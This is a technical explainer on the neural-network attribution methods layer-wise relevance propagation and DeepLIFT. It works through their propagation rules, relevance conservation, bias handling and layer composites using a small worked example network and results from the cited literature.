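# Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

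## Explaining one prediction by scoring its inputs

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT are two methods for explaining a single output of a neural network. Both start with a score at the output and pass it backwards through the network, one layer at a time, until every input has a share. Together, these shares are called an attribution. Each share is a number that measures how much one input feature contributed to the chosen output. The features are pixels in a photograph, words in a sentence, or bases in a stretch of DNA. An attribution for a photograph is usually shown as a heatmap.

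The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) summarizes the user's question as "which features mattered, and by how much?" The answer applies to one trained model's prediction for one input. It does not describe how the model behaves on other inputs, and it is not necessarily causal. The survey defines a causal effect as the change in the prediction when somebody intervenes on a feature from outside. Most attribution methods measure this only under assumptions about where the data came from, which users rarely state.

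### A network small enough to work by hand

A neural network is a stack of layers, each made up of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight, adds the products to its own bias, which is a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. The result is the neuron's activation. The nonlinear function here is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Computing all the activations from the input to the output is called the forward pass. Training fixes the weights and biases before a prediction is explained, so they count as constants.

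In a classifier, the top layer holds one raw score per class, called the logit. A final function (a sigmoid for a yes-or-no decision, a softmax for several classes) converts the logits into probabilities. Attribution methods usually explain the logit, and Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) show why with a small example in *Not Just A Black Box*, the first DeepLIFT paper. Suppose the logit is x1 + x2, followed by a sigmoid, which turns a logit of 0 into a probability of 0.5 and a logit of 100 into practically 1. If x1 is 100 and x2 is 0, the probability rises by 0.5 and x1 gets a score of 0.5. If both are 100, the probability still rises by 0.5, so each input gets 0.25. The score of x1 halves even though x1 hasn't changed, whereas explaining the logit gives x1 a score of 100 in both cases.

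The logit has its own drawback when there are several classes. A softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so an input that adds the same amount to every logit changes no probability but still gets a score on each one. Shrikumar and colleagues correct for this by subtracting from each final-layer weight the average of the same input's weights across all classes.

The following network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, which plays the part of a logit:

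h1 = ReLU(2·x1 − x2 − 1)

h2 = ReLU(−x1 + 3·x2)

y = h1 + h2

Its only bias is the −1 in h1. Take the input x1 = 2, x2 = 1. The first hidden neuron computes 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, which is positive, so h1 = 2. The second computes −2 + 3 = 1, so h2 = 1. The output is y = 3. An attribution method has to determine how much of this 3 is due to x1 and how much to x2.

### The gradient and gradient×input

An obvious choice of scores is the gradient, the list of derivatives of the output y with respect to each input. Each derivative is the rate at which y changes when that input changes slightly and the other is held fixed.

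The gradient follows from the chain rule. Each path from an input to the output contributes the product of its weights and the slopes of the nonlinear functions along it, and the derivative with respect to an input is the sum over all its paths. A ReLU has slope 1 where its argument is positive and slope 0 where it is negative. At (2, 1), both hidden neurons have positive arguments, so every slope is 1 and each path contributes just the product of its weights. For x1, the path through h1 contributes 2 and the path through h2 contributes −1, for a total of 1. For x2, the two paths contribute −1 and 3, for a total of 2, so the gradient is (1, 2).

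In practice, a single backward pass computes the derivatives for all inputs without listing the paths. It starts at the output with the value 1 and works down, multiplying by slopes and weights and adding up the values that arrive at each neuron. A ReLU whose argument was negative in the forward pass blocks everything that reaches it from above.

Multiplying each derivative by the value of its input gives gradient×input. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) describes the product as combining the size of a feature with the sensitivity of the prediction to it. In the example, x1 scores 2 × 1 = 2 and x2 scores 1 × 2 = 2. The scores add up to 4, but the output is 3.

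The bias accounts for the missing −1. Around (2, 1), with both ReLUs open, the network is identical to a plain linear formula:

y = (2·x1 − x2 − 1) + (−x1 + 3·x2) = x1 + 2·x2 − 1

The first two terms are the two scores, and the constant belongs to neither input. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove the general version for ReLU networks of any depth:

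f(x) = Σ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σ bₖ · ∂f/∂bₖ

The first sum adds up gradient×input over the inputs. The second adds up every bias in the network, each multiplied by the derivative of the output with respect to it. In the example, the first sum is 4, the bias is −1 and that derivative is 1, so the total is 4 − 1 = 3. If a ReLU network has no biases, the second sum is zero, so gradient×input adds up to the output exactly, and doubling the input doubles the output. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) restates and proves the identity for each class, and its numerical check agrees to about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error.

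The bias term is seldom as small as in this example. Real networks have a bias in almost every neuron, and normalisation layers, which rescale activations using running averages, add constants that also act as biases. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that in practical networks these are often much larger than the explicit biases. Biases can also make the scores jump. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) give the example of a single ReLU with a bias of −10 in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. At x = 9.99 the neuron is off, and x and the bias both score zero. At x = 10.01 the output is 0.01, and gradient×input gives 10.01 to x and −10 to the bias. The scores sum to the output in both cases, but a heatmap shows only the score of x, which jumps from 0 to about 10 while the output barely changes.

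### Sensitivity and contribution

x2 is twice as important as x1 according to the gradient (1, 2), but the two are equally important according to gradient×input. The scores differ because the gradient measures sensitivity, or how much a small change in a feature would change the output, while gradient×input measures contribution, or how much the feature's present value raised or lowered the output.

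Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with money. A linear model predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments:

C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2

The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar is better put into the second investment, whatever the present holdings are. Suppose that the person has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second. The first contributes 1.05 × 100,000 = 105,000 dollars and the second 10 × 1,000 = 10,000, for a total of 115,000. (The paper gives the second contribution as 1,000, which is inconsistent with its own total.) The first investment's contribution is more than ten times the second's, which reverses the ranking. Ancona and colleagues use the term local attribution for sensitivity and global attribution for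 contribution relative to a baseline, which here is an investment of zero.

Two inputs can also have the same gradient but opposite explanations. Landecker, Thomure and colleagues (2013), in *Interpreting Individual Classifications of Hierarchical Networks*, consider a linear classifier with weights (2, 2). It outputs 6 − 2 = 4 on the input (3, −1) and −2 + 6 = 4 on (−1, 3). The gradient is (2, 2) both times. Only the contributions, (6, −2) for the first input and (−2, 6) for the second, show which feature made the output positive.

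An image classifier's sensitivity map for the class "car" shows which pixels would make the picture more or less of a car if they changed, but the person looking at it usually wants to know what makes the picture a car in the first place (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017, *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*). Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) reject the gradient alone for much the same reason in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, the paper that introduced LRP. Their classifiers output a positive number when the object is present and a negative one when it is absent, so a prediction needs explaining relative to the points where the output is zero. A function's value at a point is not directly related to its slope there, and following the slope need not lead to any nearby zero.

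Sensitivity is the right thing to compute for someone who wants to alter a prediction with the smallest possible change to the input. LRP and DeepLIFT are designed to measure each input's contribution to the prediction instead.

### Why a nonlinear network has no single obvious division

In a linear model, each feature's contribution is its own term. Nonlinear networks mix the features, so removing one at a time can give misleading scores, as the example network shows. If x1 is set to zero and x2 stays at 1, h1 falls to 0 and h2 rises to 3, so the output is still 3. If x2 is set to zero and x1 stays at 2, h1 is 3 and h2 is 0, so the output is also 3. Both inputs therefore score 0, but setting both to zero lowers the output to 0, so their scores would have to add up to 3.

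Ancona and colleagues proved a theorem about this kind of conflict. They require the scores in any group of features to add up to the change in the output when the whole group is set to zero. The methods they study, which include one form of LRP and one form of DeepLIFT, meet this requirement for groups of every size only if the model behaves linearly, because one number per feature is not enough to record what the features do in combination.

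The combined part must still be divided among the individual inputs. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) splits a network's output into the effects of each input alone and the joint effects of sets of inputs. In the example, relative to an all-zero input, x1 and x2 each produce 3 alone and also produce 3 together, so their joint effect is −3. Assigning half of it to each input gives (1.5, 1.5), while assigning all of it to x2 gives (3, 0). Both lists add up to the output, and nothing in the network favours one over the other, so a preference for the even split has to come from a principle such as symmetry.

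Removing inputs one at a time can also overcount their contributions. Shrikumar and colleagues use the function min(x1, x2) as a test case, which a small ReLU network can compute and which needs both inputs. At (3, 5) the output is 3. Setting either input to 0 reduces the output to 0, so each input gets a score of 3, and the scores add up to 6. The gradient assigns all the credit to x1, the smaller input, and none to x2, even though the output would be 0 without x2.

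Requiring the scores to add up to the output still allows misleading scores. Bach and colleagues point out that, even in a linear model, one could divide the output in proportion to the absolute size of each term. For the classifier with weights (2, 2) and input (3, −1), this changes the contributions from (6, −2) to (3, 1). The total is still 4, but the second feature now appears as evidence in favour, even though it lowered the output. Excluding such scores requires a further rule.

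Biases add a difficulty unrelated to interactions. A linear function of D inputs has D weights and a constant, but an attribution has only D scores. From this, Srinivas and Fleuret derive an impossibility result for piecewise-linear functions, which include ReLU networks. In general, no set of input scores can both stay the same throughout a region where the network is linear, as a measure of sensitivity should, and let us recover the output from the scores and the input. Srinivas and Fleuret solve this by scoring the biases too. LRP and DeepLIFT score only the inputs, so they have to handle the constants in other ways.

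Sarpong and Commey conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method", and the choice of assumptions matters in practice. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both put the features in the same order. The methods may disagree because they divide different quantities, so the disagreement doesn't prove that any of them is broken, but it makes a heatmap hard to interpret without knowing the rule behind it.

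### Where the two methods came from

The idea of passing contributions backwards is older than either method. *Visual Explanation of Evidence with Additive Classifiers* (Poulin et al., 2006) dealt with models whose score is a sum of one term per feature, where each term is that feature's contribution. Landecker and colleagues extended this to layered networks in 2013 under the name contribution propagation. In their method, each neuron divides its contribution among its inputs in non-negative fractions that sum to one. Bach and colleagues published LRP in 2015, for neural networks and for an older family of image classifiers. They required the total score to stay the same from layer to layer (conservation), and their main rule allows negative shares, so it can show that an input works against the others. *RUDDER* (2018), a paper on reinforcement learning, describes LRP as an extension of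 contribution propagation. DeepLIFT came from a group at Stanford working partly on DNA sequences. It divides the difference between the model's output on the given input and its output on a chosen reference input. The 2016 preprint also proposed gradient×input, and the 2017 paper by Shrikumar and colleagues replaced the preprint with a fuller version that can treat positive and negative contributions separately.

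## Relevance conservation in layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach and colleagues define LRP by constraints on its scores. Different procedures can give different scores for the same prediction and all count as LRP, because the definition, as they stress, is neither an algorithm nor an optimisation problem with a single best solution. The constraints involve the relevance of each neuron and the message carried by each connection. A message is the part of a neuron's relevance that goes to one of its inputs.

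Let Rₖ be the relevance of neuron k and Rᵢ←ₖ the message from k to its input i. The relevance of the output neuron is the explained output, f(x). Everywhere else, two equations must hold:

Σᵢ Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ (the messages leaving a neuron add up to its relevance)

Rᵢ = Σₖ Rᵢ←ₖ (a neuron's relevance is the sum of the messages arriving at it)

It follows that neighbouring layers have the same total relevance. To prove it, add up the relevance in the lower layer and change the order of summation:

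Σᵢ Rᵢ = Σᵢ Σₖ Rᵢ←ₖ = Σₖ Σᵢ Rᵢ←ₖ = Σₖ Rₖ

The first step uses the second equation and the last step uses the first. Applying this result layer by layer from the output down shows that the input scores add up to f(x). *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) compares this to Kirchhoff's law for electric circuits, by which the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out.

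Sarpong and Commey point out that conservation at every layer implies completeness. For this reason, they group LRP with DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, and say the methods differ in how they distribute the total. The totals are equal only if the output on the reference is zero, because LRP distributes f(x), while the other two distribute the difference between f(x) and the output on the reference.

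### The proportional rule

The constraints don't specify how large each message should be. The first formula that Bach and colleagues propose copies the proportions of the forward pass. Input i has activation aᵢ and adds aᵢ·wᵢₖ to the sum in neuron k, so it receives the corresponding fraction of k's relevance:

Rᵢ←ₖ = (aᵢ·wᵢₖ / zₖ) · Rₖ

Here zₖ is the whole sum, including the bias, that neuron k computes before applying its nonlinear function. This rule is LRP-0, which *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (Koenen and Wright, 2023) calls the simple rule. The nonlinear function affects the neuron's activation, and therefore how much relevance the neuron receives from above, but the rule splits that relevance according to the sum alone. The rule therefore works even for functions that have no derivative.

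In the example network at (2, 1), the output has relevance 3. The hidden neurons add 2 and 1 to it, so h1 receives 2 and h2 receives 1. The sum in h1 is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, made up of 4 from x1, −1 from x2 and −1 from the bias. The fraction for x1 is 4/2, and its message is (4/2) × 2 = 4. The other messages follow in the same way:

| | from h1 | from h2 | relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
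| x2 | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| bias of h1 | −1 | | −1 |
| total | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The two inputs have the same scores as under gradient×input, as they do in any network with only ReLU nonlinearities.

The fraction 4/2 means that x1 receives 200 per cent of h1's relevance, and the negative messages offset the excess. When an input's contribution has the opposite sign to the neuron's sum, the input receives relevance of the opposite sign to the neuron's relevance. Mixing signs makes the rule unstable because when positive and negative contributions almost cancel, zₖ is close to zero and the fractions become very large.

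Suppose that x2 stays at 1 and x1 falls to 1.01. The sum in h1 is now 2.02 − 1 − 1 = 0.02, and the fraction for x1 is 101. But the relevance of h1 is only 0.02, so the message to x1 is 2.02. At x1 = 0.99, h1 is off and the message is zero. With the messages from h2 included, the score of x1 changes from 1.01 to −0.99, that of x2 from 2 to 3, and that of the bias from −1 to 0. The output is 2.01 and conservation holds at both points.

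In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) prove that jumps of this kind always sum to zero over the inputs and biases. The size of the jumps depends on the contributions that cancel in the neuron, however small the change to the input. On the image classifier VGG-16, adding noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁵ changed the LRP-0 heatmap by 1.5 per cent, compared with 0.06 to 0.11 per cent for the other rules they tested.

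### Relevance lost to the stabiliser

The epsilon rule keeps the denominator away from zero. It replaces zₖ with zₖ + ε if zₖ is zero or positive and with zₖ − ε if it is negative, where ε is a positive constant. The fractions no longer sum to one, so some relevance disappears. *Explaining Hyperbolic Neural Networks via Geometry-Aware Relevance Propagation (2026)* gives the exact amount for a layer without biases. Each neuron loses the fraction

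ε / (|zₖ| + ε)

of its relevance. A neuron whose sum is 99 times ε loses 1 per cent, and one whose sum equals ε loses half.

Setting ε = 1 in the hidden layer of the example, with the output layer unchanged, raises the denominator of h1 from 2 to 3 and that of h2 from 1 to 2. The messages from h1 are then 8/3 to x1, −2/3 to x2 and −2/3 to the bias, and those from h2 are −1 to x1 and 3/2 to x2. The relevance is now 5/3 for x1, 5/6 for x2 and −2/3 for the bias. The total is 11/6 instead of the original 3, because the stabiliser has absorbed 7/6.

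The loss also changes how the inputs compare. They were tied at 2 under LRP-0, but x1 now scores twice as much as x2, because x2 got its positive score from h2, the weaker neuron, which lost half its relevance while h1 lost only a third. The inputs alone now add up to 2.5, which is closer to the output of 3 than their total of 4 under LRP-0. This is a coincidence, because the bias's negative relevance partly offsets what the stabiliser absorbed.

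If a neuron has negative relevance, the stabiliser shrinks a negative amount, so the layer's total goes up. *Analyzing Classifiers (2015)*, which applies LRP to image classifiers, describes the stabiliser as absorbing or generating relevance and counts this as violating conservation.

Some users want the relevance loss that the stabiliser ε causes. Arras and colleagues explain that the stabiliser absorbs relevance where the contributions to a neuron are weak or contradict each other, so a large ε tends to leave only the most salient parts of an explanation. The same formula therefore acts as a numerical safeguard when ε is tiny and as a filter when ε is large. Bach and colleagues note that a very large ε absorbs all the relevance. Ancona and colleagues prove that LRP with this rule can be written as a modified gradient, assuming that ε is small enough to ignore. They point out that conservation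 requires the same condition.

### Relevance absorbed by biases

Even without a stabiliser, the inputs in the example add up to 4 instead of 3. Under LRP-0 the messages from neuron k to its inputs sum to

Rₖ · (1 − bₖ/zₖ)

where bₖ is the bias. For h1 the factor is 1 + 1/2, so a neuron with relevance 2 passes 3 to its inputs. A positive bias in an active ReLU has the opposite effect and absorbs relevance.

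Many authors write the bias as the weight of an extra neuron whose activation is always 1. That neuron receives relevance like any other input but has no lower layer to pass it to. Total relevance is conserved if we count these bias neurons. A heatmap leaves them out, so its scores add up to the output only if the relevance held by all the biases and stabilisers sums to zero. Recent papers often state this condition explicitly. *Playing the network backward (2026)*, for instance, describes relevance as conserved except for the share that biases and stabilisers absorb.

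There are at least two ways to give the relevance of the biases back to the inputs. Bach and colleagues suggest redistributing it among the neuron's inputs, and in their linear example each of the V inputs receives an equal share b/V. The other way is to leave the bias out of the denominator, as they do when they first present the rule. The three treatments give different scores in the example:

| Bias of h1 | x1 | x2 | Sum of the inputs |
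|---|---|---|---|
| kept in the denominator, with its own relevance of −1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| kept in the denominator, then shared equally | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| left out of the denominator | 0.67 | 2.33 | 3 |

In the last row, h1 divides its relevance of 2 in the ratio 4 : −1, which gives 8/3 to x1 and −2/3 to x2. The input relevances sum exactly to the output in both the second and third rows, but x1 and x2 receive equal relevance in one, while x2 receives 3.5 times as much as x1 in the other.

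Each repair has a flaw. Equal sharing also gives relevance to inputs whose value is zero, such as black pixels, which added nothing to the sum. Leaving out the bias can give an input's relevance the wrong sign. If a neuron has one input that contributes −1 and a bias of 3, its sum is 2, so it is active. Without the bias, the input's fraction is −1/−1 = 1, so the input receives all the neuron's relevance with a positive sign, although it lowered the activation. This can't happen if the bias is zero or negative, because the input contributions to an active ReLU must then have a positive sum. Montavon and colleagues recommend forcing biases to be zero or negative during training, mainly to match the theory behind one of the LRP rules. Their sample code for that rule sets the bias to zero in the backward pass.

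Training the network without biases also avoids the problem. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models (2020)* names this as a way to get exact conservation, provided that the propagation rule itself loses no relevance. Koenen and Wright point to another solution, which DeepLIFT uses. A bias is the same for every input, so subtracting the activations on a reference from the activations on the input cancels it.

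Constants other than biases can also hold relevance. Image transformers divide a picture into patches and add to each one a positional embedding, a list of numbers that encodes the patch's position. An attribution that covers only the content of the patches omits any relevance that reaches these embeddings. *Revisiting LRP (2025)* measured the embeddings' share of the total relevance in three sizes of the image transformer DeiT. It was 16.75 per cent in the smallest, 22.39 per cent in the middle one and 9.22 per cent in the largest.

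### Why conserved scores can still be wrong

A neuron with n inputs sends n messages, and conservation imposes one equation on them. In the example network, conservation therefore allows any pair of input scores that adds up to 3, including (3, 0) and (−100, 103). Bach and colleagues acknowledge that a decomposition satisfying the layer equations is neither unique nor guaranteed to be meaningful. Their counterexample is the rule described earlier that shares relevance by absolute size, which conserves f(x) but gives every input a score with the same sign as the prediction.

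The same thing happens when we share relevance this way at each neuron of the example network. h1 divides its relevance of 2 between x1 and x2 in the ratio 4:1, and h2 divides its relevance of 1 in the ratio 2:3. x1 receives 1.6 from h1 and 0.4 from h2, so its score is 2. x2 receives 0.4 from h1 and 0.6 from h2, so its score is 1. These scores add up to exactly 3, while the LRP-0 scores of the inputs alone do not. However, x1 receives a positive message from h2 even though it lowered h2's sum by 2.

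*Analyzing Classifiers* proposes using absolute values instead of the stabiliser, since they prevent contributions from cancelling in the denominator and lose no relevance. The drawback it mentions is that the signs are lost.

Bach and colleagues require positive scores to stand for evidence in favour of the prediction and negative scores for evidence against it, but the two message equations don't enforce this interpretation. Bach and colleagues also suggest constraining the messages so that, when a neuron's relevance and sum are both positive, an input with a larger positive contribution receives at least as much relevance as one with a smaller positive contribution. Sharing by absolute size satisfies this too, because the constraint doesn't mention negative contributions.

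Gibaru and Nyiri make the missing choice explicit by starting each rule from a set of numbers from the forward pass, one per connection, which they call a reference. This is unrelated to DeepLIFT's reference input. If the numbers entering each neuron don't sum to zero, exactly one conserving flow of relevance follows their proportions and signs at every neuron. Using the signed contributions as the reference gives LRP-0, and using only the positive ones gives the z-plus rule. The theorem doesn't determine which reference is right, and they add that it doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. On VGG-16, the rules they tested all conserved the output to within rounding error once the bias neurons were counted, but differed in the signs of their heatmaps, in how much relevance they left to the biases and in their measured faithfulness.

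Conservation therefore guarantees that the relevance at the output equals the sum of the relevance assigned to the inputs and to any identifiable constants. The propagation rule determines whether each input receives the right share.

Montavon and colleagues argue that conservation lets a user read each score as a share of the prediction and add scores together. For example, a user can add the scores for a pixel's three colour values, or for all the pixels inside an object's outline. They cite work by Lapuschkin and colleagues that compared the relevance inside the box around an object with the relevance outside it, to measure how far a classifier relied on the background. A user can also follow only the relevance that passes through a particular hidden neuron. Conservation makes a pooled score a share of the prediction, but scores can be pooled without it. Montavon and colleagues note that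 squared derivatives can also be added together, and these sum to the squared length of the gradient.

A fixed total also makes relevance scores comparable across layers. In *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) set the total relevance to 1 and assign a part of it to every path from an input to the output. A neuron's relevance is the sum over the paths that run through it, much as the probability of an event is the sum of the probabilities of the cases it covers, except that relevance can be negative. A score of 0.2 then means a fifth of the total in any layer. If every layer lost an unknown amount, a neuron near the input could score lower than one near the output just because less relevance had reached its layer.

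Checking conservation also helps to find errors. *XAI for Transformers (2022)* shows that gradient×input loses almost the whole total at each layer normalisation, a standard transformer component that recentres and rescales activations. *HiLRP (2026)*, an LRP method for image transformers, reports that if its special rule misses a normalisation layer, each token's relevance sums to exactly zero, which corrupts the attribution without raising an error. A missing total is good evidence of an error, though a correct total is much weaker evidence that the scores are right. *HiLRP* also argues that a setting which favours positive contributions changes a heatmap's look and sign balance but not its validity, because conservation holds for every value of the setting. The same argument would make sharing by absolute size valid, since that also conserves the total.

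## The propagation rules of LRP and how they are combined

LRP rules differ mainly in how they treat negative contributions. LRP-0 lets them offset the positive ones, which makes it unstable when the two nearly cancel. The alpha-beta rule, which comes from the same paper by Bach and colleagues, keeps the two kinds apart. Let zᵢₖ = aᵢ·wᵢₖ be the contribution of input i to neuron k, and let + and − mark its positive and negative parts. The message is

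Rᵢ←ₖ = (α · zᵢₖ⁺ / Σⱼ zⱼₖ⁺ − β · zᵢₖ⁻ / Σⱼ zⱼₖ⁻) · Rₖ

where both sums include the bias. The inputs that raised the neuron's sum share α times its relevance, and those that lowered it share −β times its relevance. Together they receive (α − β)·Rₖ, so Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, require α − β = 1. Some papers put a plus sign before β and require α + β = 1, which makes β negative but leaves the rule unchanged.

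In the example network with α = 2 and β = 1, h1 has relevance 2. Its only positive contribution is the 4 from x1, so x1 receives 2 × 2 = 4. x2 and the bias contributed −1 each, so they split −1 × 2 = −2 equally and receive −1 each. h2 has relevance 1 and sends 2 to x2 and −1 to x1. The total scores are 3 for x1, 1 for x2 and −1 for the bias.

This calculation still uses the proportional rule in the output layer, where h1 and h2 both contribute positively. The alpha-beta rule would fail there because it would turn the output's relevance of 3 into 6, with no negative contributions to receive the −β share.

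The rule also ignores how large the negative contributions are compared with the positive ones. Suppose a neuron has contributions of 100 and −1 and a relevance of 99. LRP-0 returns 100 and −1. With α = 2 and β = 1, the messages are 198 and −99, so an input that barely mattered looks like strong evidence against the prediction. The absolute sizes of the messages add up to three times the neuron's relevance, and this can compound over many layers. This may explain why Montavon and colleagues found that these settings worked well on the image classifier CaffeNet, while α = 1, β = 0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet.

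Negative outputs cause a different error, in which inputs that raised the logit get negative scores. A logit of −5 has relevance −5, and these inputs receive positive fractions of that relevance. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, warn that this can reverse every sign in the heatmap. LRP-0 avoids the problem because its denominator is also negative, so the two negative signs cancel.

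### The z-plus and gamma rules

Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z-plus rule, which drops negative contributions altogether:

Rᵢ←ₖ = (zᵢₖ⁺ / Σⱼ zⱼₖ⁺) · Rₖ

h1 now passes its whole relevance of 2 to x1, and h2 passes its 1 to x2. The scores are (2, 1), and the bias gets nothing. Arras and colleagues mention this rule as a default for every hidden layer of an image model, since it has no free parameter and gives positive explanations. The price is that nobody can tell from the scores that x2 lowered h1, or that x1 lowered h2. Heatmaps for different classes also tend to look alike.

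The gamma rule keeps the negative contributions but gives the positive ones more weight:

Rᵢ←ₖ = aᵢ·(wᵢₖ + γ·wᵢₖ⁺) / Σⱼ aⱼ·(wⱼₖ + γ·wⱼₖ⁺) · Rₖ

With γ = 1, positive contributions count double. The contributions to h1 become 8, −1 and −1, which add up to 6, so h1 sends 8/3 to x1 and −1/3 each to x2 and the bias. Those to h2 become −2 and 6, so h2 sends −1/2 to x1 and 3/2 to x2. For the neuron with contributions of 100 and −1, the messages are about 99.5 and −0.5, so a small negative contribution stays small.

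The LRP-γ rule becomes LRP-0 at γ = 0 and approaches the z-plus rule as γ grows, as Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues point out in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022). They also note that its main inconvenience is having to choose γ for each layer.

| Rule | x1 | x2 | Bias of h1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
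| z-plus | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| gamma, γ = 1 | 13/6 | 7/6 | −1/3 | 3 |

Every total is 3, so conservation can't be used to choose between the rules, but they split that total differently. LRP-0 gives x1 and x2 equal scores, z-plus gives x1 twice the score of x2, and the alpha-beta rule gives x1 three times the score of x2.

### Why LRP-0 is noisy in deep networks

In a ReLU network, LRP-0 gives the same scores as gradient×input, so the gradient's noise carries over to its scores. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, describe gradient shattering, in which the gradient of a deep network comes to resemble white noise. In the worst case, the number of points where the gradient jumps grows exponentially with depth. They illustrate the effect with a video of an athlete lifting a barbell, where the gradient of VGG-16's "barbell" output changes much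 faster from frame to frame than the output itself.

Favouring positive contributions smooths out these jumps. To see how, write each neuron's relevance as its activation times a factor, Rₖ = aₖ·cₖ. Under the gamma rule, the factors in neighbouring layers are related by

cᵢ = Σₖ (wᵢₖ + γ·wᵢₖ⁺) · [aₖ / Σⱼ aⱼ·(wⱼₖ + γ·wⱼₖ⁺)] · cₖ

This is the chain rule with altered weights, and the bracket replaces the ReLU's slope. If γ = 0, the bracket is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. If γ is positive, the denominator stays well above zero as the neuron's activation approaches zero, so the bracket shrinks to 0 gradually.

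In the earlier example with x1 = 1.01 and x2 = 1, LRP-0 sent a relevance of 2.02 from h1 to x1. With γ = 1, the contributions are 4.04, −1 and −1, so x1 receives 4.04/2.04 of h1's 0.02, or about 0.04.

Averaging a gradient over many altered copies of the input also smooths it, but each copy requires another pass through the network, whereas LRP needs only one backward pass. On VGG-16, Samek and colleagues computed 204 LRP explanations per second, compared with 5.8 for a version of integrated gradients with 25 evaluations per image. They also describe the smoothed gradient as biased towards positive values, so a heatmap may look cleaner partly because it leaves out evidence against the class.

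### Rules for the input layer

The activation of a hidden ReLU is never negative, and zero means that the neuron did not respond. Pixels are different. Programs usually shift pixel values before passing them to a network, so some are negative, and a dark pixel can be as informative as a bright one. A negative input with a positive weight lowers the sum, so the gamma rule, which boosts positive weights, would strengthen the wrong contributions. Three rules avoid this by changing what the first layer's relevance is proportional to:

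- The z-B rule uses aᵢ·wᵢₖ − lᵢ·wᵢₖ⁺ − uᵢ·wᵢₖ⁻, where lᵢ and uᵢ are the lowest and highest values that the input can take. It suits pixels, which have known bounds.
- The w-squared rule uses wᵢₖ², and suits inputs that can take any real value.
- The flat rule gives every input of a neuron the same share.

The first two come from deep Taylor decomposition, which justifies several LRP rules mathematically. None of the three assigns relevance to biases or gives an input a message whose sign is opposite to that of the neuron's relevance.

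If both inputs in the example lie between 0 and 3, the z-B rule gives them 1.58 and 1.42. The w-squared rule gives 1.7 and 1.3, and the flat rule gives 1.5 each. The z-B scores depend on the stated bounds as well as on the input. Raising the upper bound from 3 to 10 changes them to 1.34 and 1.66, which reverses the ranking of the two inputs. The w-squared rule does not use the pixel values, and the flat rule uses neither the pixel values nor the weights.

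The flat rule makes sense in a convolutional layer because each neuron receives input from only a small patch of the layer below, so relevance stays near the neuron it came from. It is useless in a fully connected layer because each neuron receives input from the whole layer below, so every input would get the same score. Kohlbrenner and colleagues also apply the rule to several of the lowest layers to make heatmaps coarser. When applied to the entire convolutional part of VGG-16, it produces a blurred patch that shows roughly where the object is.

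### Composites

Early applications used one rule throughout the network. The later practice is to use a composite, which assigns different rules to different layers. The usual assignment, as Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe it, has three parts:

- LRP-0 or the epsilon rule with a small ε in the fully connected layers near the output
- the alpha-beta rule, with α set to 1 or 2, in the convolutional layers
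- the flat or z-B rule at the pixels

Samek and colleagues recommend the gamma rule for the lower convolutional layers. They reason that signs matter most in the top layers, because these combine features into classes, and that there are too few top layers for shattering to do much damage. The many convolutional layers below them need smoothing. *EVO-LRP*, a 2025 paper discussed below, objects that nobody has rigorously validated these intuitions.

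Some composites are simpler. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) uses a special rule in the first convolutional layer and z-plus in all layers above it. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of networks for geoscience, includes the usual composite both with and without a flat rule at the bottom.

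Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested composites by checking whether the relevance falls on the object the classifier should recognise. They used about 10,000 photographs from Pascal VOC 2007 with CaffeNet, and the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet with VGG-16. Both collections have boxes drawn around the objects. The score is the positive relevance inside the box divided by all the positive relevance in the image. The baseline is a heatmap with the same relevance everywhere.

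| Rules | Pascal VOC, all objects | Pascal VOC, small objects | ImageNet, all objects | ImageNet, small objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| composite, α = 2, flat at the input | 0.532 | 0.307 | 0.714 | 0.397 |
| composite, α = 1, flat at the input | 0.535 | 0.301 | 0.690 | 0.347 |
| LRP-0 in every layer | 0.480 | 0.236 | 0.632 | 0.236 |
| α = 2, β = 1 in every layer | 0.452 | 0.205 | 0.706 | 0.332 |
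| z-plus in every layer | 0.403 | 0.163 | 0.699 | 0.306 |
| uniform heatmap | 0.322 | 0.100 | 0.547 | 0.128 |

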